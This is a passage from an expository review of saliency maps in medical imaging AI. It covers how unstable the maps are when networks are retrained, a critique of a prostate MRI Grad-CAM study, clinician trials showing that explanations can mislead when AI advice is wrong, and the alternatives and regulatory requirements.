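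A real network builds its features during training, so nobody knows how many candidate features it has, and they are certainly not independent. Voxel labels also give some protection against chance correlations, because a rule such as "bright voxels are tumour" has to work at thousands of places in every scan, which rarely happens by luck. The risk is greater for features that stay constant within a patient, such as the scanner's noise level, which could affect whether the network marks anything at all or how large a region it marks.

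Testing a model on new patients from the same hospital will usually reveal whether it relies on a pattern that matched the training labels by chance, because the pattern matches the new labels only half the time and accuracy falls. The test won't reveal a shortcut such as a caliper mark, because the new images contain the mark too. A saliency map doesn't show which of the two the model relies on, because a faithful map would highlight either.

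### Equal accuracy, different maps

Training begins from random weights and presents the data in random order. To see how much this affects saliency maps, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a classifier, ResNet18, on the same photographs. Their accuracy was between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average $\mu$ of the 30 maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

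$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

If this signal-to-noise ratio is below 1, the networks' maps differ by more than they have in common. Plain gradient maps scored 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the shared part. Woerl and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other networks and several other methods:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
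| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

SmoothGrad didn't help, because it averages over noise $\varepsilon_n$ in the image while the network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Removing the variation between networks requires an average over $R$ separately trained sets of weights $\theta_r$:

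$$\text{SmoothGrad: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x S_{\theta}(x + \varepsilon_n) \qquad\qquad \text{Retraining: } \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla_x S_{\theta_r}(x)$$

More noisy copies give a cleaner picture of one network, but that picture needn't look any more like the next network's.

Last-layer Grad-CAM was by far the most stable method, but its map in a ResNet has only 4 × 4 cells for these 128 × 128 pixel images, so the maps can't differ much. In a U-Net, a Grad-CAM map from the end of the decoder is close to a copy of the logits. Two networks that draw the same mask will therefore give much the same map even if they use different evidence, which makes stability a very weak reason to trust the map.

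Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found similar instability on chest X-rays. They repeatedly trained a DenseNet to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs), using 77,483 labelled images from a public collection, and accuracy was about 76%. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If the classifier is right with frequency $A$, the two networks' consistency is $1 - 2|A - 0.5|$, which is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. Average consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for integrated gradients, so the classifier was right about 83% and 92% of the time.

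This measure is harsh, because a faint speckle in all of one network's maps would be enough to identify that network, even if a radiologist saw no difference. But when Watson and colleagues compared the SHAP maps of two networks on three random X-rays, they found differences in the lungs and heart as well as in the background.

Training on more patients probably wouldn't entirely fix this instability. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from 191,757 patients, although they used electrocardiograms, which are signals rather than images. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks from different random starts. All the networks performed well, with average AUROCs above 0.95. Yet for most of the 12 saliency methods, the maps of networks trained for the same diagnosis had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65.

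SmoothGrad did best, at 0.82. However, its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues randomised all of a network's weights, so some of that stability seems to come from the electrocardiogram rather than from what the network learned. Grad-CAM's correlations varied the most, although it had been the most stable method in the experiment on photographs, so we can't assume that any method will be stable on a new task.

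Some of the brain areas a map highlights stay the same after retraining. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, trained five classifiers to detect Alzheimer's disease from maps of grey matter, each on a different selection of patients. Test accuracy was between 86% and 90%. They searched for a small region where adding grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy, rather than using gradients. All five results had a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus, which the disease is known to damage, among their five most important brain areas. The putamen and the thalamus each appeared in only one top five. Training a single network would not have shown which of its five areas would reappear after retraining. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that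 the maps also changed when the group retrained the same network five times, although its performance did not.

Two different maps can both be faithful, since each explains a different network. A hospital that uses one fixed network needs only the map for that network. The instability matters when someone draws a general conclusion from one network, such as "this tumour can be recognised by its rim". It also matters when a company retrains its product, because the evidence behind the masks may change even if the Dice score stays the same.

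### The missing experiment on segmentation

All these networks were classifiers, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of the number of patients. Researchers do retrain segmentation networks, but mostly to compare accuracy. Asare and colleagues trained their foot ulcer network five times, and its best validation Dice score was between 0.799 and 0.807 each time. *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026) trained a U-Net five times with each of two loss functions and tested it on 25 MRI cases of the spleen. The standard deviation of the Dice score between runs was 0.008 with one loss function and 0.023 with the other. Stable scores don't imply stable maps. In the X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, masks were much more repeatable than saliency maps.

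No published study appears to isolate the effect of training-set size on saliency maps for segmentation. A researcher could train the same U-Net on 25, 50, 100 and 200 patients, with several random starts and several selections of patients at each size, and compare the maps for the same test lesions. The target set would have to be the same for every network, such as the voxels they all marked, or the maps could differ just because the masks do. Smaller sets will probably give less stable maps, since more rules fit 25 patients than 200, but nobody knows how large the effect is or where it levels off.

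### How little a few clean maps prove

Instability is easy to miss because people usually look at only a few maps. The calculation for rare artifacts also works in reverse. If $n$ independent scans all look clean, setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on $p$, the proportion of scans with a fault:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 30 clean scans, the bound is 9.5%, so the fault could still affect nearly one patient in ten. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean scans.

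*Assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness through the combined analysis of prostate MRI* reports that a classifier's Grad-CAM heat overlapped the lesion in each of 20 randomly selected patients. Even if the heat missed the lesion in 14% of all patients, a random sample of 20 would still show no misses about one time in twenty.

The formula assumes that the scans are independent and randomly chosen, and that the inspector would recognise the fault. Thirty slices from three patients provide little more information than three independent scans, for which the bound is 63%. If someone chose the maps for a figure because they looked good, the formula gives no valid bound.

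### A prostate cancer study

Gunashekar, Bielak and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for CNN-based prostate tumor segmentation in multi-parametric MRI* (*Radiation Oncology*), trained a 3D U-Net on 122 patients from the university hospital in Freiburg to outline the prostate and any tumour in it. They tested it on 15 other patients whose prostates had been removed. Experts could therefore mark the tumour on slices of the organ itself, which gave the study an unusually good reference for its masks.

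The network learned from random patches of 64 × 64 × 16 voxels. Each patch covers about 50 × 50 × 48 mm, enough to hold much of a prostate, so patches from the same patient must often have shown the same tissue. The network learned from 122 patients, no matter how many patches were drawn from their scans.

The average Dice score was 0.62 for the prostate. For tumours, it was 0.32 against the radiologists' outlines and 0.31 against the tissue slices (the abstract swaps these two figures). Experts also disagree about these tumours, and earlier studies found average Dice scores of roughly 0.5 between them. In five of the 15 patients, the network's score was 0.1 or less.

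Gunashekar and colleagues made 3D Grad-CAM maps from the average logit over a set of output voxels. They then turned each map into a mask by keeping the values above a threshold, and compared it with the reference mask:

| Threshold (map scaled from 0 to 1) | IoU, tumour | IoU, prostate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

They call the result at 0.50 "a strong correlation" and conclude that the maps show no sign of a "clever-Hans" artifact, meaning a shortcut. But an IoU of 0.15 is not strong, and even a high IoU would not rule out a shortcut, because IoU measures only plausibility.

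The choice of layer is a more basic problem. The feature maps reportedly came from the network's last convolutional layer. In a typical U-Net, a Grad-CAM map from that layer would be little more than a copy of the network's logits, so it would add little to the predicted mask. The results fit this explanation, since the network's Dice scores correspond to IoUs of about 0.19 for the tumour and 0.45 for the prostate, close to those of the heat maps.

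They also checked the maps by randomising the network's weights. When the whole network was random, the similarity to the original map fell to zero. When they randomised layers separately, the average similarity was 0.26 on one measure and 0.22 on another, and some of the scan's structure remained visible. They attribute the remaining similarity to skip connections and see it as a sign of robustness. They conclude that the network "passed all sanity checks", although a copy of the logits would pass such checks too.

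Gunashekar and colleagues don't report training a second network from a different random start or testing the effect of altering the highlighted tissue. The paper displays maps for three of the 15 test patients. Even if the researchers inspected all 15 and found no shortcut, the upper bound on how often shortcuts occur would be 18%. All the patients had confirmed cancer and came from the same hospital, so the study can't show what the network does with a healthy prostate or images from another hospital's scanner.

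They found a likely reason for the five failures by going back to the MRI scans. Four of those patients had a markedly enlarged prostate, a common benign condition, and the fifth had residual bleeding from a biopsy. Making a gradient map for each false region and then editing the highlighted tissue in the image might have helped show whether the network mistakes benign nodules for tumours.

### Weighing the remedies

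The most direct way to reduce the noise from random starts is to average maps over several networks. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so five networks reduce it by a factor of about 2.2 and 30 by about 5.5. For signed gradients, the average map is exactly the gradient map of an ensemble that averages the networks' logits. A hospital that runs this ensemble can use the map, but for a hospital that runs a single network, the map explains a different system from the one in use.

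An average map can also mislead by combining features that no single network uses together. If half the networks find a nodule by its texture and half by a caliper mark, the average highlights both. The spread between networks should therefore appear next to the average. Outside imaging, *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* retrains a network 50 times and reports a distribution for each importance score. Averaging doesn't remove chance patterns if every network trained on the same patients, since they could all learn the same patterns. Removing them requires training each network on a different selection of patients, as in the Alzheimer's experiment.

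Comparing regions instead of pixels takes less computation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores the regions of a map and correlates the scores between networks. The correlations stayed stable across random seeds, although individual maps can vary. This helps with conclusions about a whole dataset, but a clinician looking at one patient's map doesn't know whether retraining the network would change it.

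Pretraining gives every copy the same starting weights, for example from a network trained on photographs. When Woerl and colleagues fixed the starting weights, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but it stayed below 1 because the order of the data was still random. Maps from Watson and colleagues' DenseNets were inconsistent even though the networks were pretrained. Pretrained copies may also inherit the same flaw, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

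Choosing cases by a fixed rule takes almost no effort. A paper with 15 test patients can show all 15 maps. If there are hundreds of patients, researchers can decide in advance to show a random sample, the cases with the lowest Dice scores and every scan with a visible artifact. *Unbiased identification of cell identity in dense mixed neural cultures*, a microscopy study, reports the random seed that selected its Grad-CAM images, so readers can check the selection. Researchers could still try several seeds and report the best one.

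Scans from another hospital can expose both chance patterns and local shortcuts. A fall in the Dice score on those scans is a warning by itself, and saliency maps add less. When Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues repeated their search on an Australian dataset with the same five networks, each network's important areas changed little, with similarities of 0.89 to 0.99 out of 1. A map can therefore hold up on new patients and still change when someone retrains the network. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) found that 62 of the 75 studies it reviewed had not tested the robustness of their explanations.

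## What clinicians conclude from a map

In a clinic, nobody retrains a network or edits a scan to check a heat map. The clinician sees one patient's scan, a contour and some heat, and has to decide what to make of them. If a network has outlined a liver tumour and the heat lies on the tumour, the clinician might draw any of four conclusions:

1. This contour is right.
2. This contour rests on the lesion.
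3. The network has learned the disease.
4. The network is safe on my patients.

### What each conclusion needs

A contour is right if it follows the tumour's edge, so the evidence is the scan itself, perhaps with an earlier scan or a biopsy. The heat map adds almost nothing, because a network can rely entirely on the tumour and still draw its edge 5 mm too far out, or draw the edge perfectly with the help of a caliper mark.

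A saliency map is meant to show whether the predicted contour depends on the lesion. To conclude that it does, a clinician needs a saliency method that has passed deletion tests on the same network, a statement of which output pixels the map explains and, ideally, the network's output on an edited copy of the scan. Without these, the clinician can only argue from the overlap between the highlighted region and the tumour, and that argument is weak for a segmentation network.

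The claim that a network has learned a disease applies to everyone, with or without the disease. Testing it requires scans of healthy people and scans from many patients, edited to remove the suspected shortcuts. One patient's map is a sample of one, so even if that scan is clean, the upper bound on the proportion of faulty cases is still 95%, and the network could be relying on something else in nearly every other patient.

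A network's safety depends on the hospital's scanners, patients and clinicians. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network draws a seriously wrong contour in 50 of 1,000 patients. If clinicians correct 90% of these, 5 remain uncorrected. If reassuring heat maps make clinicians less watchful and they correct only 70%, 15 remain, so the hospital is less safe even though the network is just as accurate. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

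### When the advice is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. A randomly chosen group of 226 also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

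Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with AI, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians using the biased model did much worse than they would have done alone, whether or not they saw explanations. The explanations recovered 2.3 of the about 11 points lost, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss, but the trial rules out a full recovery.

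In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at when explanations mislead. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but mostly weren't radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: a suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a text explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right in 70% of cases. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because a map that correctly showed the model relying on a shortcut would presumably be rated low.

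Averaged over all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated the cases by the quality of the explanation and the correctness of the advice. Good-looking maps beside wrong suggestions misled people, as did poor maps beside correct ones. In these mismatched cases, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. When the two matched, accuracy with both map and text was 6.3 points higher than with the suggestion alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone, so the map alone added only about 2 points.

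A clinician can't use this result to decide when to trust a map, because applying it requires knowing whether the advice is right. Maps could still help on average if wrong advice usually came with odd-looking maps, and Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice tended to get much lower ratings. But they chose their cases to spread the ratings as evenly as possible. Ordinary practice has a different mix of cases, so their overall result doesn't show whether maps would help or harm there.

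When the suggestion was wrong, participants given only a text explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a map. If the text was mostly correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than if they had no explanation.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. They compared local explanations, which concern the image at hand, with global ones, which concern how the system reaches its conclusions in general. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists, and each physician read eight X-rays (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). Here too, the type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they weren't aware of it. A doctor who says the heat map made no difference may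 therefore be mistaken.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for text written by language models. Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format they know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### What the map adds to the prediction

Many studies compare clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who have both a prediction and a map. If the second group does better, the prediction alone may be responsible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and a few of these isolate the effect of the map.

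In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it amounts to seven readings out of 875. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so looking at the scan again could account for some of the gain. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse.

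Other results in the review are no more favourable to maps. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with coloured saliency maps than without them. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell when the researchers added tumour location maps to a simpler display. In another experiment, 92 radiologists reading mammograms didn't rely less on wrong suggestions when they saw heat maps, although the researchers had drawn these maps by hand instead of computing them. When a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during the COVID-19 pandemic, the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

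Some studies report benefits. Jabbour's clinicians gained slightly more from the standard model when they saw explanations. Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations helped physicians who weren't specialists in the task, though according to its title they benefited from *correct* advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also showed participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, agreeing with it more often can only raise accuracy, so neither result shows how the same explanations would work when the AI is wrong.

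Ud Din and colleagues also describe a system for grading narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound video, which improved diagnosis in clinical use at three centres. The system used Grad-CAM, but the improvement may have come from the grading. Two smaller studies, with nine and four readers, found that readers were more accurate after seeing explanations, but both studies had a high risk of bias.

### Liking a map and reading better with it

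Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the accuracy results. The review counts how many studies found a positive or negative effect on each outcome (the rest found a mixed effect or none):

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 0 |
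| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 2 |

These counts cover all kinds of explanation, not only heat maps. The row for diagnostic decisions also makes explanations look more helpful than they were. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of it came from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. Many of the studies are small (the median is ten clinicians), and only eight had a low risk of bias.

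More trust in the AI's advice is a benefit only if the advice is reliable. Only the six studies that tested safety could show whether it is, and their results are evenly split. Both positive results came from formats designed to make clinicians reconsider, such as showing evidence for and against the same diagnosis. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases chosen because the AI was wrong.

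*Visual explanations for polyp detection* (Hicks, Storås and colleagues, 2024), the survey closest to the polyp networks, measured only opinion. In it, 54 medical professionals from eight countries saw ten colonoscopy images that a network had classified as containing a polyp or not, two of them wrongly. Each image came with a Grad-CAM map and a SHAP map, and the participants chose the more helpful one. At the end, 30 said Grad-CAM alone would be useful in practice, 14 wanted both, 3 wanted SHAP alone, 3 wanted neither, and 4 said either would do. But agreement on the better map for individual images was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.049, where 1 is perfect agreement).

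One participant found Grad-CAM easy to understand because the red part was mostly in the same place as the lesion. Another wanted SHAP's colours changed to red for disease and green for healthy tissue, although the colours showed whether a region supported the network's prediction. Hicks and colleagues suspect that the preference for Grad-CAM was largely superficial, and warn that doctors who expect the highlighted area always to match the lesion have misunderstood what an explanation is for. The researchers didn't measure whether either map helped anyone find a polyp or notice the two errors.

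Kayser and colleagues measured both preference and accuracy in the same people and found that the two did not match. Participants liked text best and saliency maps least, even less than no explanation. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with saliency maps than with text, although the classifier was the same. Yet it was text that led them to accept wrong suggestions. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what the AI showed them. A hospital that chooses software based on which explanations its doctors prefer could easily choose the kind that misleads them most.

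### From diagnoses to contours

These trials tested advice about a diagnosis or a grade. In the review's closest result for segmentation, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged "segmentation explanations" of fetal ultrasound scans useful in 72.4% of cases. These explanations seem to have been outlines of anatomical structures, so the study doesn't show whether a heat map helps anyone judge an outline. It also reports perceived usefulness, not accuracy.

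Clinicians can check a liver contour more easily than a classification such as "pneumonia, 82%", because the contour is drawn on the scan and the edge of the liver is usually visible. They can see an error and drag the line to the right place. A saliency map doesn't help much with this. High saliency over the stomach may explain why the contour bulges to the left, but the clinician would correct the bulge the same way without knowing the reason. A saliency map laid over the scan can also hide the edge that the clinician needs to see.

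The diagnostic trials are more relevant when the scan is ambiguous. Experts often disagree about the outline of a prostate tumour, and a small bright spot on a brain scan may or may not be a multiple sclerosis lesion. In such cases, accepting the contour means accepting a diagnosis, and heat on the suspected lesion could persuade a doubtful clinician as it did the readers of chest X-rays. The effect might even be stronger, because a segmentation map will probably show heat around its target set whether or not the lesion is real.

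Reading a saliency map also takes time. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, a decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 39.6 with a saliency map. The difference is small for one X-ray, but a patient with 30 brain lesions has 30 maps, each of them three-dimensional. One of the doctors surveyed by Hicks and colleagues said there was no time to check explanations during a colonoscopy.

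A randomized trial could test whether saliency maps help clinicians correct contours. Researchers could give clinicians a set of contours, some with deliberate errors, and randomly assign each clinician to see no map, the real map, or a fake map that just highlights the contour. They would measure the accuracy of the corrected contours, the number of errors missed and the time taken. If clinicians did as well with the fake map as with the real one, the information in the gradients would not be helping them.

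### Uncertainty maps and quality checks

An uncertainty map shows where the network's segmentation is unreliable, not what it is based on. Researchers can make one with dropout, as in Wickstrøm's polyp experiments, or by comparing several separately trained networks. If the map is bright along the side of a tumour that touches a blood vessel, the surgeon knows to look more closely there. The surgeon can't tell from a saliency map that highlights the same vessel whether the contour there is wrong.

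A hospital can check a network's uncertainty estimates against experts' masks. If the network gives 10,000 voxels a tumour probability of 80%, the experts should have marked about 8,000 of them as tumour. The hospital can't check a saliency map this way.

A quality check is an even simpler option. The software might predict the Dice score of each contour, or warn that a liver has an implausible volume or that a scan looks unlike the training data. Suppose 10 of every 100 contours need correction, and the check flags 8 of these 10 and 18 of the 90 good ones. The clinician then has 26 flagged contours, about a third of which need correction, and 74 unflagged ones, including 2 that need correction. A hospital can measure the actual figures on its own patients and decide whether the check is worth the extra work.

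Neither tool detects a shortcut that the network uses with confidence. If five networks learned from ultrasound images with caliper marks, they may agree perfectly on a contour that depends on those marks, so the uncertainty map shows no uncertainty there. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, recommends sending high-uncertainty cases to an expert, but cautions that a system can't determine whether its own estimates remain reliable in an unfamiliar setting. Clinicians may also look less carefully at unflagged contours.

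There is also little evidence from clinicians on uncertainty maps and quality checks, since only two of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues concerned uncertainty. The main argument for these tools is that they address the clinician's decision about whether to correct a given contour.

### Can a map justify a single decision?

Durak and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether to explain networks after they are trained. Critics think this is the wrong approach for high-stakes medicine, because the explanation may not reflect how the network reached its result. They prefer networks designed to be interpretable. Durak and colleagues find this persuasive where an interpretable network performs equally well, but they still consider maps crucial for auditing the opaque networks that hospitals already use.

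*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explaining a single prediction lets a doctor check whether it rests on an unusual pattern that might signal an error. It contrasts this with laboratory tests, whose individual results nobody can explain. But the comparison can also support the critics. Doctors act on a blood test because the laboratory has validated it, and hardly anyone asks for an explanation of one patient's potassium level. The comparison isn't exact, since the chemistry behind a blood test is well understood and the inner workings of a segmentation network are not. Still, it is a reason to study the network across many patients rather than attach a heat map to each prediction.

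Much of the disagreement is about whether clinicians can notice an error from a map. Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that they sometimes can, when the map highlights an obviously wrong area. Jabbour's trial suggests that this isn't enough to protect them from a biased model. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians didn't look at saliency explanations any more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe.

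Training would help doctors interpret saliency maps. Supporters of the maps often call for it, as do Hicks and colleagues, whose participants were confused about the colours. Training could teach a radiologist what a target set is, why the choice of layer matters and why heat on the lesion proves little. But it couldn't teach anyone to recognise an unfaithful map by eye because, as Durak and colleagues point out, a plausible map looks the same whether or not it is faithful. Detecting an unfaithful map requires tests on the network, which the vendor or the hospital's engineers have to run before the map reaches the clinic.

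Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to confirm a finding independently even when the map highlights the right area. If two methods give very different maps, they recommend consulting the validation data, telling the vendor or the informatics team, and judging the case without either map, rather than choosing the map that matches intuition. They also advise radiologists to check whether the network is responding to labels or artifacts in the image, and to report it if so.

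A radiologist following this advice would investigate odd heat but wouldn't approve a result just because the heat is where they expected it. But radiologists will often lack the numbers to judge how odd the heat is, since researchers rarely assess their explanations formally. Durak and colleagues cite a count in which only one of 179 radiology studies that included explanations formally measured their quality.

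### What regulators ask for

Jabbour and colleagues write that recent regulatory guidance has called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors, and Ud Din and colleagues say that regulators increasingly require explainability. Two other reviews from 2026 describe the rules in more detail, and the requirements they describe are weaker.

According to Durak and colleagues, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device in the United States however transparent it is, so adding a heat map doesn't exempt it from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, something about how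 the model works.

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these devices so that users can interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that the Act doesn't prescribe saliency maps or any other method. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but Durak and colleagues report that this right doesn't apply to medical devices. They also report that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.
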